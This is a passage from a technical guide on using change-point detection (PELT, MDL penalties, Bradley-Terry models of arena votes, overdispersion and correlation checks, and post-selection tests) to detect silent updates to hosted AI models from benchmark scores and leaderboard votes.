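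Even a full version change can be hard to see in the average. With 100 fresh questions a day, an auditor would probably miss both version changes that Cacioli studied, each of which raised the average by less than 3 points.

An existing tracker works near the bottom of this range. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, the company Marginlab gives Anthropic's coding tool 50 tasks a day from SWE-Bench-Pro, a test of software engineering, and also reports weekly and monthly figures. If the tool passes about half the tasks and the outcomes are independent, chance alone can move one day's score by 14 points either way. Segmenting 60 days of results would give a 50% chance of finding a lasting 7-point shift and a 90% chance of finding one of about 9.4 points. Repeating the same tasks every day would raise both chances.

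A tester can afford more questions when the answers are short. The last row's 2,400 questions a day correspond to the hourly test of 100 multiple-choice questions described earlier, which would cost about $332 a year. That test could find a lasting shift of about 1 point, but only in the model's ability to answer that kind of question. Testing a coding agent that takes several minutes per task would be far too expensive at that rate.

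Choosing better questions can help as much as asking more of them. Chauvin and colleagues show that, for small changes to a model, the power of the best possible test depends on a single signal-to-noise ratio, which combines how far the change moves the model's output probabilities with how random the output is. An auditor can raise that ratio by choosing questions well. If a small update affects only the 30 uncertain questions in the 100-question example, asking only those gives the same evidence with 30% of the calls.

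## Segmenting head-to-head votes

An auditor who can't run thousands of test questions may be able to use judgements people have already made. In an *arena*, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The best-known arena opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, and later became LMArena and then Arena. Its visitors can vote that the left answer is better, the right answer is better, the two tie, or both are bad. They learn the models' names only after voting, so they can't base their votes on the models' reputations.

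Unlike a test mark, a vote depends on two models. A model's win rate can fall because the model got worse or because the platform paired it with stronger opponents, so the segment cost has to account for the opponent.

### The Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model gives every competitor a strength $\theta$. The chance that model $i$ beats model $j$ depends only on the difference between their strengths:

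$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j)}} .$$

Multiplying a difference in strength by 400/ln 10, or about 174, converts it to Elo points, so a 50-point lead is a difference of 0.288.

For vote $t$, let $x_t$ be the first model's strength minus the second's, and let $y_t$ be 1 if the first model wins and 0 if it loses. The cost of segment $j$ is the negative log-likelihood,

$$C_j=\min_{\theta}\sum_{t\in j}\Big[\ln\big(1+e^{x_t}\big)-y_t x_t\Big].$$

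If only two models are ever compared, this cost is the same as the pass-or-fail cost. With more models it has no simple formula, and the best-fitting strengths may not be finite. According to *CoArena* (2026), a finite best fit exists only if every model has a chain of wins leading to every other model. A model that loses all its votes in a short segment has no such chain, so its best-fitting strength there is minus infinity.

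### Ties

About a third of arena votes have no winner. LMSYS, the research group that then ran the platform, counted a tie as half a win and half a loss in its ratings (*Chatbot Arena*, 2023). This treats a tie as evidence that the two models are equally strong. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, found little support for that. Ties were hardly more common between models with similar ratings, but they were about 37% more likely on the easiest prompts. Rating systems that ignored ties also predicted later votes, including ties, slightly better.

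Counting ties as half-wins weakens the evidence of a real change. If 65% of votes are decisive, a cut that would gain 10 nats from the decisive votes alone gains only about 6.5. Half-wins can also create a false change. If the stronger of two models keeps winning two-thirds of the decisive votes while the share of ties rises from 30% to 40%, its score falls from 61.7% to 60.0%. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) found this kind of drift in real votes. Between pairs of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month, while the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend in 2024.

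A common way to program half-wins also doubles the segment cost. *SciArena* (2025) describes copying every vote, then scoring half of the tied votes as wins for the first model and half as wins for the second. An auditor who reuses such code has to double the penalty to match.

*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) uses Davidson's model for some of its analysis. This model gives ties a separate parameter, $\nu$. If $x$ is the difference in strength, the chances of a win, a loss and a tie are in the proportions $e^{x/2} : e^{-x/2} : \nu$. The odds of a win among decisive votes are $e^{x}$, as in the Bradley-Terry model. An auditor can therefore drop the ties and use the Bradley-Terry formula, as the calculations below do.

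### Segmenting a whole ranking

Li, Wang and Rinaldo (2022), in *Detecting Abrupt Changes in Sequential Pairwise Comparison Data*, let every competitor's strength change at each change-point. Their method looks for the segmentation that minimises

$$\sum_{j=1}^{m+1} C_j+\gamma(m+1),$$

where $m$ is the number of changes and $\gamma$ is the penalty. Charging for segments instead of changes adds the same amount to every segmentation, so it doesn't affect the choice. They also limit how large a strength can be, which keeps the fit finite in short segments.

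The search uses optimal partitioning without pruning and allows a cut after any comparison. A second step then refines the date of each change. It takes a window covering the nearest two-thirds of the segment on either side, fits one set of strengths before a trial cut and another after it, and moves the cut to the position with the lowest total cost. Each window should contain only one true change, so errors in the other dates have less effect on the refined date.

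Li and colleagues prove that the method finds the right number of changes, with high probability, if the segments are long enough. When any two of the $M$ competitors can meet, the shortest segment must contain many more comparisons than

$$\frac{m\,M^2\ln(nM)}{\kappa^2\,p^4},$$

where $n$ is the total number of comparisons and $p$ is a lower limit on the weakest competitor's chance of beating the strongest. The size of a change, $\kappa^2$, is the sum of the squared changes in all the strengths.

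Doubling the number of competitors therefore requires about four times as many comparisons to detect a change of the same size. If only one model changes, this happens for two reasons. The penalty for a cut grows with $M$ because each cut adds a new strength parameter for every competitor. The evidence per comparison also shrinks, because random pairing puts the changed model in only $2/M$ of the comparisons.

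Lopsided matches increase the requirement because their results are predictable and so provide little information about a change in strength. Halving $p$ multiplies the bound by 16, or by 4 if the record contains only one change. Li and colleagues conjecture that no method could succeed under a much weaker condition.

### Simulations and basketball

In their main simulations, Li and colleagues spaced the competitors' strengths evenly, with the strongest beating the weakest 90% of the time. Each change reversed the ranking or rearranged its two halves. No existing method handled several changes in comparison data, so they built a baseline from *wild binary segmentation*, which looks for the best single cut in many random stretches of the record. The table shows the results of 100 runs per setting. The error is the largest distance, counted in comparisons, from any true change to the nearest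 estimate or from any estimate to the nearest true change.

| Competitors | Comparisons per segment | Changes | Right number, Li and colleagues | Mean error | Right number, rival | Mean error, rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 500 | 3 | 100 | 9.2 | 100 | 15.2 |
| 20 | 800 | 3 | 100 | 9.0 | 40 | 240.5 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 2 | 100 | 13.4 | 79 | 111.9 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 3 | 100 | 12.4 | 57 | 412.3 |

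Whenever the competing method got the number of changes wrong, it found too many. It searched only 50 random stretches to save time, and searching more might have improved its accuracy.

These results provide little evidence about silent updates, because the simulated changes were very large. The smallest had a $\kappa^2$ about 200 times that of one model moving by 50 Elo points among 10 competitors, and about 1,500 times that of the same move among 100.

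The method was less accurate when fewer competitors changed strength. In another test with 20 competitors and 800 comparisons per segment, each change shuffled the strengths of randomly chosen competitors. With all 20 shuffled, the method found the right number of changes in every run. With 10 shuffled, it did so in 67 of 100 runs, and the mean error rose from 24 comparisons to 363. A silent model update usually changes the strength of only one competitor, and probably not by much.

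Li and colleagues also segmented the results of 24 American professional basketball teams from 1980 to 2016. Their method found seven changes, and the rival method found four. They match their periods to well-known events, such as the Chicago Bulls' dominance in the 1990s and the rise of the Golden State Warriors after 2013. These matches are weak evidence, because nobody knows the true number of changes and, over 36 seasons, some notable event falls near almost any date. Han and Lee's method, which combines PELT with an MDL penalty, found nine changes in the same seasons.

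### Adding covariates

Han and Lee let each competitor's strength depend partly on known features, called *covariates*. For basketball, they used a team's average salary, three-point shooting and rebounds. In simulations with three changes and 10 to 50 competitors, their method found the right number of changes in 96% to 100% of runs without covariates and 96% to 98% with them. On the same data, Li and colleagues' method found the right number in 69% to 93% of runs without covariates and 60% to 95% with them.

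The penalty is a more likely reason for the advantage than the covariates. Li and colleagues chose their penalty by cross-validation, fitting the odd-numbered comparisons and testing on the even-numbered ones, and Han and Lee suggest that such tuning is difficult when segments are short. The covariates probably don't explain the advantage. They stay constant for each competitor, and the constraints on the model leave it with the same number of free strengths as the plain Bradley-Terry model, so it can't fit a segment any better.

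Han and Lee's printed criterion multiplies the misfit by 1.44, which converts it to bits, but leaves the penalty in nats. A cut therefore needs only about 69% of the improvement in fit that it would need if both terms were in the same unit.

The simulated changes must also have been larger than the description implies. It gives strengths between −0.3 and 0.3 in the runs without covariates, so even the strongest competitor would beat the weakest at most 65% of the time. With 10 competitors and 400 comparisons per segment, if such strengths were randomly redrawn at a change, a cut there would improve the fit by about 8 nats on average, while the MDL penalty for a cut is about 31 nats.

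Covariates that vary from vote to vote, such as the difference in length between the two answers, can improve the fit. LMArena uses features like this in its style-controlled leaderboards. But if a silent update makes a model's answers longer and voters prefer the longer answers, adjusting for length removes part of the change an auditor is looking for.

### One model with known opponents

An auditor who suspects one model doesn't need to re-estimate the whole ranking at every cut. They can keep only the votes that involve this model and treat its opponents' strengths as known. Let $o_t$ be the strength of the opponent in vote $t$, and let $y_t$ be 1 if the model under study wins. The segment cost becomes

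$$C_j=\min_{\theta}\sum_{t\in j}\Big[\ln\big(1+e^{\theta-o_t}\big)-y_t(\theta-o_t)\Big],$$

with a single unknown, the model's own strength. The known $o_t$ is an *offset*, which adjusts each vote for the difficulty of the match.

The best $\theta$ makes the expected number of wins in the segment equal the actual number, and a program can find it in a few steps. The program needs only the number of wins and the number of votes against each opponent, because the sum of the terms $y_t o_t$ is the same for every segmentation. Running totals give both counts for any stretch of days.

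PELT and the MDL penalty then work as they do for pass rates, because each segment still has one estimated number. If every vote compares the model with the same opponent, such as a frozen reference, the cost is the same as for pass-or-fail results.

Holding the opponents' strengths fixed greatly reduces the number of votes needed to detect a change. For example, an arena might have 100 models of about equal strength, random pairing and a 60-day record, with one model moving by 50 Elo points on day 30. With the opponents fixed, the auditor needs about 1,440 decisive votes involving that model on each side of the change for an even chance of finding it. The whole arena would collect about 72,000 votes in that time. A criterion that re-estimates all the strengths is penalised for 99 new parameters at the change, and would need roughly 7 million votes across the arena on each side.

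The offsets also prevent false changes. Suppose a model receives 100 decisive votes a day and never changes. For 30 days, half its opponents are equally strong and half are 100 Elo points weaker, so it wins 57% of its votes. For the next 30 days, the platform replaces the weaker opponents with ones 100 points stronger than the model, and its win rate falls to 43%. If we segment the raw win rate, a cut at day 30 gains about 59 nats, far above the full MDL penalty of 8.4. With the right offsets, the same strength fits both periods and the cut gains almost nothing.

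The auditor can estimate the offsets by fitting an ordinary Bradley-Terry model to votes between the other models only. If votes involving the model under study were included, a change in that model would affect its opponents' estimated strengths. The opponents should be models that are meant to stay fixed, ideally ones with open weights. A new opponent's rating still has a standard error of about 11 Elo points after 1,000 decisive votes, so it's better to leave new opponents out until they have more. A constant error in an offset is harmless while the mix of opponents stays the same, but it can look like a change in the model under study when the mix shifts.

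Other versions of the model under study make poor opponents. Bakshi and colleagues found that in votes between versions of one model, the log-odds of the stronger version winning were 1.37 times what the Bradley-Terry model predicts. If a new version is 50 points stronger than the old one, Bradley-Terry predicts it will win 57% of their matches, but it would win about 60%. If a platform starts pairing the two, the new version could therefore appear to improve when it hasn't changed. In the largest public log, about 89% of votes are between unrelated models, so leaving out votes between related ones discards little data.

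A vote against an opponent of very different strength adds little evidence. At a gap of 400 points, it provides only a third as much evidence about a small change as a vote between equally strong models.

Real votes also scatter more than the statistical model predicts. In the same log, Bakshi and colleagues found about 1.7 times the expected variance in the results between pairs of models. Some of the excess arises because particular pairs consistently deviate from the predictions, which doesn't create change-points while the mix of opponents is stable. The auditor can use votes between unchanged models to measure the ratio of actual to expected day-to-day variance, then divide the segment cost by that ratio.

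Like the rest of the method, this one-model version appears to have no published test on arena votes.

### Why published ratings are no substitute

A model's Arena rating can fall when the model hasn't changed and stay almost level when it has. Running PELT on a rating history could therefore flag updates that didn't happen and miss ones that did, even though Arena publishes ratings more often than votes. The same problem affects the website *Arena AI Model ELO History*, which collects the leaderboard scores every day and presents falling scores, judged by eye, as signs of hidden degradation.

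One reason to segment the votes rather than the ratings is that the ratings pool old and new votes. LMSYS explains that the Bradley-Terry fit uses the whole history and assumes that performance never changes, so the order of the votes doesn't matter. Suppose a model with 10,000 votes suddenly gets 50 points weaker. After 2,500 more votes against similar opponents, its rating has fallen by only about 10 points, and after 10,000 more by about 25. PELT would have to fit steps to this long slope and could date the change much too late. Ratings on neighbouring days also share nearly all their votes, so a chance deviation persists for weeks and can look like a new segment.

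OpenAI switched the GPT-4 API from its March version to its June version on 27 June 2023, but LMSYS at first pooled the votes for both under one name, which hid the change. When LMSYS separated them later that year, the March version had a rating of 1201 and the June version 1152.

A model's rating also depends on other models. Only differences in strength matter, so the platform fixes the scale by giving one model a set score. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* sets Mixtral 8x7B at 1114. If new votes make Mixtral look weaker against everyone, all the other scores rise. Ranks depend even more on other models, because Arena calculates each model's range of possible ranks from every model's confidence interval. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) adds that the platform has silently retired many models, which made the rankings less reliable.

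Changes to the scoring method also move the scores. When LMArena began counting follow-up votes from the same conversation as well as first votes, the scores of all the Gemini models fell. LMArena has also started reweighting models with few votes. The website's chart draws one curve per company and follows whichever flagship has the highest rating, so a bend in the curve may be a switch from one model to another.

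The older online Elo system adjusts ratings after every vote, which gives recent votes more weight, so it reacts faster than a pooled fit. However, *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) points out that online scores don't converge to the true strengths even if those strengths are constant. PELT could easily report the resulting fluctuations as a series of small model updates.

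### Public vote logs

An auditor who wants individual votes can start with three public releases from the arena:

| Release | Votes | Models | Period | Includes answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 log | 1,799,991 | 129 | April 2023 to August 2024 | No |
| 100k release | 106,134 | 55 | June to August 2024 | Yes |
| 140k release | 135,634 | 53 | April to July 2025 | Yes |

The August 2024 log is the most useful for segmentation because it is by far the longest. Each record has the two model names, the vote, the time, the language, the number of turns, the lengths of the prompt and both answers, and tags for features such as code and difficulty. Each record also has a scrambled code for the voter's network address, which helps identify repeat voters, although several people can share an address.

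Chen and colleagues sorted the 129 names in this log into 33 dated snapshots, 73 models with fixed open weights and 23 aliases. They excluded the aliases because they wanted to study voters. An auditor looking for silent updates could instead study the aliases and use the other 106 models as opponents.

The average model in the log has about 18,000 decisive votes, which would give a 50% chance of detecting a lasting shift of about 25 Elo points midway through the record. The 140k release averages only about 3,300 per model, which would give the same chance of detecting a shift of about 50 points. These detection estimates assume that votes are independent and spread evenly over the record, but many models were in the arena for only part of each period.

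The August 2024 log doesn't contain the text of prompts or answers, so an auditor who finds a change can't compare what the model wrote before and after it. The log also doesn't record the system prompt or the sampling settings, and Chen and colleagues warn that these can change while the model's name stays the same. Answer length is a partial substitute, because a new system prompt or output limit often makes answers longer or shorter. The auditor can therefore segment the lengths as a separate series.

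The 140k release includes full conversations and each vote's position in its session. About 70% of the votes are the first in their session. After a decisive vote, the platform gives the winning answer to two newly drawn models as context for the next question, so later votes depend partly on what other models wrote. LMArena officially launched the interface with these follow-up votes on 27 May 2025. An auditor who segments all the votes could find a drop in every Gemini model around that date. Keeping only the first vote of each session avoids this.

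## Checking that the change-points are not artefacts

The MDL penalty assumes that outcomes are independent and that each segment has one constant pass rate. When a stream breaks either assumption, PELT usually reports too many change-points. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz found this problem in the default settings of all three common kinds of detector they tested, including penalised segmentation. Noise that occasionally jumps, or stays high for several batches, looks like a change.

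A stream can also shift for a real reason unrelated to the model, but it is easier to rule out statistical artefacts first. Checking should start with problems that affect the whole record, because they distort every later check.

### Overdispersion

*Overdispersion* means that scores vary more between batches than independent outcomes with one success rate would. To measure it, the auditor compares the scatter inside the segments with the binomial variance:

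$$D=\frac{1}{B-m-1}\sum_{t=1}^{B}\frac{(k_t-n\hat p_t)^2}{n\hat p_t(1-\hat p_t)},$$

where $B$ is the number of batches, $m$ is the number of change-points, $k_t$ is the number of passes out of $n$ in batch $t$, and $\hat p_t$ is the pass rate of the segment that contains it. If the outcomes are independent, $D$ should be close to 1. In a 60-day record with no change, chance alone puts it between about 0.67 and 1.39 in 95% of cases.

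If $D$ is 2, every gain overstates the evidence by a factor of two. In the 60-day record with 100 questions a day and no real change, the chance that the gain from any single cut exceeds its full MDL penalty is at most about 0.35% when $D$ is 1. When $D$ is 2, that limit rises to about 26%. To correct for this, the auditor should divide the segment cost by $D$ and leave the penalty unchanged. False cuts fit the noise and so lower the estimate of $D$, so the auditor should also estimate it from the differences between neighbouring batches.

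Paraphrased questions are one likely cause of excess variance. Kaplan wrote six versions of each question and resampled whole questions when estimating errors, because answers to the same question tend to agree. If an auditor asks a few fresh questions a day in six wordings each, and marks on the same question have a correlation of 0.3, the daily total has 2.5 times the binomial variance. Kaplan also cites a 2026 finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. Underestimating standard errors by that much would inflate the gains from adding a change-point by a factor of 2.8 to 6.3.

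Scores from hosted models aren't necessarily overdispersed. Tschisgale and Wulff's published GPT-4o scores imply a dispersion ratio of about 1.02, compared with about 1.7 for arena votes.

### Correlation between neighbouring batches

If a slow server or a busy period affects several batches in a row, their errors don't cancel as quickly as independent errors would. Over a long segment, the variance of the total grows by the factor

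$$c=1+2\sum_{k\ge1}\rho_k,$$

where $\rho_k$ is the correlation between the noise in batches $k$ steps apart. In a first-order autoregressive, or AR(1), process, each batch carries over a fixed share $\rho$ of the previous batch's noise, and $c$ equals $(1+\rho)/(1-\rho)$. A correlation of 0.5 between neighbours makes it 3.

If the noise is correlated from day to day, neighbouring scores stay correlated after subtracting each segment's average. Subtracting the averages is essential because a real change also makes neighbouring scores correlated. In the 60-day example, where the score falls from 81% to 67%, neighbouring raw scores have a correlation of about 0.7 even though the noise is independent.

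Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz recommend multiplying the penalty by $c$, which is equivalent to dividing the cost by $c$. An auditor who uses the Gaussian cost needs a larger correction if they estimate the variance from differences between neighbouring observations. Positive correlation shrinks those differences, which makes the variance estimate too small, so at $\rho=0.5$ the method overstates gains by a factor of 6 rather than 3.

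The alternative is to remove the correlation before segmenting. *Changepoint Detection As Model Selection* describes a program called AR1Seg, which estimates $\rho$ while treating the jumps at change-points as outliers. It then subtracts $\rho$ times the previous score from each score and segments the result. The subtraction can create a false change-point next to a real one. With $\rho=0.5$ and a fall from 81 to 67, the adjusted series stays at 40.5, drops to 26.5 for one day and then settles at 33.5. The search may treat that day as a separate segment, so AR1Seg has an optional step that removes surplus cuts.

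Modelling the correlation directly may work better. *An Efficient Likelihood Ratio Test for Online Changepoint Detection* (2026) reports that an online detector with a built-in autoregressive model found changes sooner than versions that ignored the correlation or removed it beforehand. This advantage depended on estimating the correlation accurately, which is hard with a short record. With 60 independent batches, the measured correlation between neighbours can easily be 0.2 or -0.2, even though the true correlation is zero.

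Some analysts thin the data instead, but the results can be hard to interpret. In *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents*, Kopteva (2026) sampled posts about every six hours from Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents. A test for a pattern in 106 of these observations gave a p-value of 0.006, which rose to 0.085 when Kopteva kept only every fourth one. Correlation between observations may have made the first p-value too small, but thinning would have raised the p-value about as much for a real pattern of the same strength, because so few observations remained.

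### Slow drift

A method that can fit only steps will fit a gradual change as a series of abrupt ones. Suppose the pass rate falls steadily from 80% to 70% over 60 days. At 100 questions a day, a change-point in the middle improves the log-likelihood by about 10 nats on average, which is more than its penalty of 8.4, even though nothing abrupt happened that day. Asking more questions makes this worse, with two false change-points expected at 500 questions a day and three at 2,400.

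The symptom of slow drift is a run of change-points that all move the score in the same direction, with scores that still slope inside the segments. Haynes and colleagues simulated data whose average wandered slowly between real changes. The standard AIC, BIC and Hannan–Quinn penalties all produced many false positives, and the penalty that gave the right number of changes was much higher than any of these.

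The auditor can also fit a straight line as an alternative explanation. For the even slide, a line gains about 13.3 nats and the best step gains 10. For a sudden change in the middle of the record, the line gains only three-quarters as much as the step. A difference of three nats isn't decisive, so a modest test will often leave it unclear whether a provider switched versions overnight or over several weeks.

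*Detecting Abrupt Changes in the Presence of Local Fluctuations and Autocorrelated Noise* (2020) allows for both kinds of change. When the underlying level moves from $u$ to $\mu$ between two observations, the charge is

$$\min\{\lambda(\mu-u)^2,\ \beta\}.$$

Small movements therefore add only a small penalty, and no jump adds more than the change-point penalty $\beta$. The setting $\lambda$ controls how heavily drift is penalised. PELT can't minimise this objective, because the level in one segment affects the penalty for the next, so the method uses a search related to functional pruning. The method is probably worth the extra work only for long records with frequent batches.

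### Cycles

A regular cycle can cause false cuts in the same way. Suppose a model always passes 78% of questions on weekdays and 84% at weekends. With 2,400 questions a day, separating the weekends raises the log-likelihood by about 38 nats a week, while the penalty for the two cuts is about 17 nats. PELT would then report about 16 changes in 60 days. With 100 questions a day, the weekly gain is under 2 nats, which is too little to cause false cuts.

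If change-points keep falling on the same weekdays, the auditor should check whether scores a week apart are more alike than scores four or five days apart. Kopteva did this for Moltbook and found that similarity kept falling as the gap passed one week, which is evidence against a strong weekly cycle.

The simplest remedy is to segment weekly totals, but this makes the dates less precise. The auditor can keep daily dates by giving each weekday an offset in the log-odds of passing, just as the vote model adjusts for each opponent's strength.

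It's important to confirm that a cycle exists before removing it, because subtracting a chance pattern adds noise to future scores. A real cycle should appear in both halves of the record. The cycles that Tschisgale and Wulff fitted add up to a swing of 0.139 on a scale from 0 to 1, but chance could explain most of that. Changes in server load don't necessarily affect scores. In *Agents of Discovery*, GPT-4.1 responded faster at the weekend, but its average results stayed fairly stable.

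### Single bad batches

A single bad day produces two cuts one day apart, with similar pass rates before and after. If a model that normally passes 81 of 100 questions passes only 55 one day, isolating that day improves the fit by about 17.5 nats, just above the combined penalty of about 15.2 for the two cuts.

A minimum segment length of two days would prevent this false alarm, but not one caused by an outage that the auditor's script records as 100 wrong answers. Even if the outage is averaged with a normal day, treating the two days as a separate segment improves the fit by about 80 nats, so PELT would report a two-day fault. The auditor should remove the suspicious batch and run the search again. If the cuts disappear, they depended on that batch alone, and the auditor may find the cause in the log of failed calls. This check is also useful near a real change, because one bad batch can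 shift the change's estimated date.

### Solving for every penalty

Estimates of the overdispersion and correlation are uncertain, so the auditor should check how the segmentation depends on the penalty. Running PELT on a grid of penalties repeats work where the segmentation stays the same, and can miss segmentations that are best only for a narrow range of penalties. CROPS (Changepoints for a Range of Penalties), which Haynes and colleagues introduced, finds every segmentation that is best for some penalty in a chosen range.

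Let $Q_m$ be the lowest total segment cost with $m$ changes. The penalised total, $Q_m+\beta m$, is a straight line when plotted against the penalty $\beta$, and the best segmentation is the one whose line is lowest. CROPS first runs PELT at the two ends of the range. If the numbers of changes there, $m_0$ and $m_1$, differ by more than one, it runs PELT again where the two lines cross:

$$\beta=\frac{Q_{m_1}-Q_{m_0}}{m_0-m_1}.$$

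If this run finds a new number of changes, CROPS repeats the process on each side. If it finds $m_1$ changes again, no other segmentation is best for any penalty in between. The whole search takes at most $m_0-m_1+1$ runs when the two counts differ.

In the paper's example, PELT finds 16 changes at a penalty of 5.5 and 7 changes at a penalty of 11. These two segmentations have equal penalised cost at a penalty of 7, where PELT finds 10 changes. Further runs find 13 changes at 6.2 and 8 at 8.2. Some numbers of changes, such as 9 and 11, are not optimal at any penalty.

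For the ten-day record and the plain segment cost, the single cut after day five is best for every penalty from about 0.1 to 6.8. Below 0.1, the best segmentation goes from one cut directly to three. A wide range is a good sign, but its upper end matters most. If overdispersion and correlation could together inflate gains threefold, a change should have to survive three times the usual penalty.

Haynes and colleagues also plot the total cost against the number of changes and look for an "elbow", where adding more changes starts to reduce the cost much less. They tried this on magnetic-resonance readings from a borehole, whose average drifts between abrupt changes in the rock. BIC gave 218 segments, while the elbow suggested about 10 to 12. Choosing an elbow by eye leaves room for wishful thinking, so an auditor looking for silent updates should write down the rule for choosing it beforehand.

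### Two cautionary cases

Kopteva ran PELT on two measures from about 215 samples of Moltbook posts collected in April and May 2026: how similar the posts in each sample were to each other, and how far the average post had moved since the previous sample. Kopteva removed a straight-line trend from each measure, used a BIC-like score to choose the penalty, and then tried penalties about 1.7 times smaller and larger.

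| Measure | Changes at low penalty | At chosen penalty | At high penalty | Dates left at high penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity within a sample | 22 | 12 | 5 | 8 April; 7, 11, 26 and 30 May |
| Movement since the last sample | 17 | 5 | 3 | 10 April; 8 and 26 May |

More than half of the 12 changes in the first measure disappeared when the penalty rose by a factor of 1.7. Even that increase may have been too small. Kopteva's estimate of how quickly the similarity measure's autocorrelation decays implies a correlation of about 0.57 between samples six hours apart, which would require a penalty about 3.7 times the usual one. This comparison is rough because Kopteva's cost function responds to any change in distribution and is not a likelihood.

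Each surviving date in the second measure is within two days of one in the first. This is mildly encouraging, but both measures come from the same posts and could share the same noise. Kopteva calls the dates candidates and says that one should be interpreted as a real transition only if another measure also changes.

In the second case, the model doesn't fit the data at all. Liu (2025), in *Multiple change point detection based on Hodrick-Prescott and l1 filtering method*, simulated random walks of about 100 steps. Each value was the previous value plus a drift of 5 or −5 and random noise with a standard deviation of 5. When the drift changed direction twice, PELT with a penalty of 1 had a false discovery rate (the share of reported changes that are false) of 0.94. When the drift never changed, it still reported 18.8 changes on average and never more than 19.

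The limit of 19 suggests that Liu left the `jump` option of the *ruptures* package at its default of five, which allows 19 cuts in 100 observations. If so, PELT was cutting almost everywhere it could. The penalty was far too small for a cost function measured in squared units, where a common choice would have been about 230. But even 230 would have left most of the false cuts, because the series climbs by about 25 between neighbouring blocks of five and a step model can only fit that climb as a series of steps.

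Segmenting the differences between successive values fixes this. These differences have independent noise and a mean of 5 or −5, so each real change becomes a clear step that PELT could find with an ordinary penalty. A pass rate can't wander without limit like this, but a published rating built from overlapping votes can look much like a random walk over a few months.

### Calibrating on data with no change

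The most direct way to set the penalty is to run the whole procedure on records that contain no change, called *null records*. For each one, the auditor finds the lowest penalty at which PELT reports nothing. With 1,000 null records, setting the penalty to the 950th smallest of these values gives a false-alarm rate of about 5% for a whole record. An auditor who tests 20 independent series at this rate would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, so the rate for each series should be lower.

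The auditor can make null records by shuffling the order of the batches, keeping each batch whole to preserve the overdispersion. If the record contains a real change, the auditor should first subtract the segment averages. Otherwise the difference between good and bad periods is counted as noise, which in the 60-day example would make the variance 3.6 times too large and the penalty far too high.

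Shuffling also destroys any correlation between neighbours, which makes the penalty too low. In Kopteva's data, the distance between the word frequencies of neighbouring samples averaged 0.25, compared with 0.32 after shuffling, so the original order clearly mattered. Shuffling blocks of several days keeps most of the short-term correlation, but a 60-day record has only ten six-day blocks. For a short record, simulation is usually better. The auditor fits a model with a constant pass rate and the measured overdispersion and correlation, then generates as many records as needed, although a poorly fitting model can give the wrong penalty.

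One way to check for artefacts is to test a real model that hasn't changed. Kaplan calls this a null test, in which two samples from the same model should show no difference. A self-hosted model is certain to stay the same, but testing it misses the effects of a provider's busy servers. Testing a pinned snapshot includes those effects, but the provider might change the snapshot.

Real null records are also scarce. If a detector raises no alarm in $n$ null records, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as $1-0.05^{1/n}$, at 95% confidence (Şenol, 2026, *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*). This upper bound is 22% for 12 records, and lowering it to 5% takes 59. Collecting 59 records of 60 days each from one model would take almost ten years. An auditor should use simulated records to set the penalty and a few real ones to look for obvious failures.

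Şenol's experiments show two ways that calibration can go wrong. In one, conversations of constant difficulty were meant to serve as null records, but the models' accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within 20 turns as the conversation grew. For most settings, no accuracy threshold could meet the 5% target. In the other, Şenol removed that decline and set thresholds using GPT-4o-mini. The accuracy detector raised no alarms in 12 null conversations with that model but 3 in 12 with Llama-3 70B, so it's safer to calibrate each model separately.

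### Testing a change-point after finding it

An ordinary z-test divides the difference between the averages before and after a cut by the standard error. This test is not a valid way to confirm the cut, because the search chose the date that makes the difference look large. In a 60-day record with no change, the best cut would pass the test at the usual 5% level roughly half the time.

The ordinary p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if nothing has changed. It is always small for a cut that PELT has reported. PELT reports a cut in the middle of the 60-day record only if it gains at least 8.4 nats, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.00004, so even a false cut there would have a p-value that small or smaller. Carrington and Fearnhead (2024), in *Post-selection inference for quantifying uncertainty in changes in variance*, explain that when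 there is no change, a valid p-value should be equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1.

Jewell, Fearnhead and Witten (2019) developed a valid test for change-points found by penalised segmentation, the kind of search PELT performs, in *Testing for a Change in Mean After Changepoint Detection*. The test raises or lowers the scores on each side of a detected change-point to vary the difference between their averages, and finds every difference for which the search would still report that change-point. It then calculates how often, among only those cases, chance would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one.

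The correction can be large. Suppose PELT reports a cut whenever its gain exceeds 8.4 nats, and no other cut competes with it. A gain of 10 nats then has an ordinary p-value of 0.000008 but a valid p-value of about 0.19. For a gain of 15 nats, the valid p-value is about 0.001.

The test doesn't count the evidence that the cut needed to exceed the penalty, and in a calibrated search that evidence is already strong, so a p-value of 0.19 doesn't mean that the change is probably false. Valid tests are more useful after a search with a low penalty, which finds more candidates and leaves more evidence for the test. With a penalty of 5, the same gain of 10 would have a valid p-value of about 0.005, though the auditor would have more cuts to test and would need to correct for that.

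*Exact Post-Selection Inference for Changepoint Detection and Other Generalized Lasso Problems* (2016) gives an example with 100 simulated points and one real change. A method set to find two changes found the real one and a false one, and a test that accounts for the search gave a small p-value only for the real one. *Post-Selection Inference for Changepoint Detection Algorithms* (2018) extended such tests to binary segmentation and related methods. These early tests lose power because they compare the data only with data sets that match it in unnecessary detail, such as the order in which the search found the changes. In one simulated example, Jewell and colleagues dropped some of these restrictions and confirmed five more real changes with no extra false ones. *Improving Power by Conditioning on Less in Post-selection Inference for Changepoints* (2023) relaxes the restrictions further.

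Jewell and colleagues also offer a version that compares a fixed number of batches on each side of the cut. An auditor could use it to test for a change within a week of the reported date, so that a different change two months away can't produce a positive result. Both versions assume independent Gaussian noise and a penalty fixed in advance, so the p-value is invalid if the auditor chooses the penalty from an elbow plot or doesn't correct for correlation between batches.

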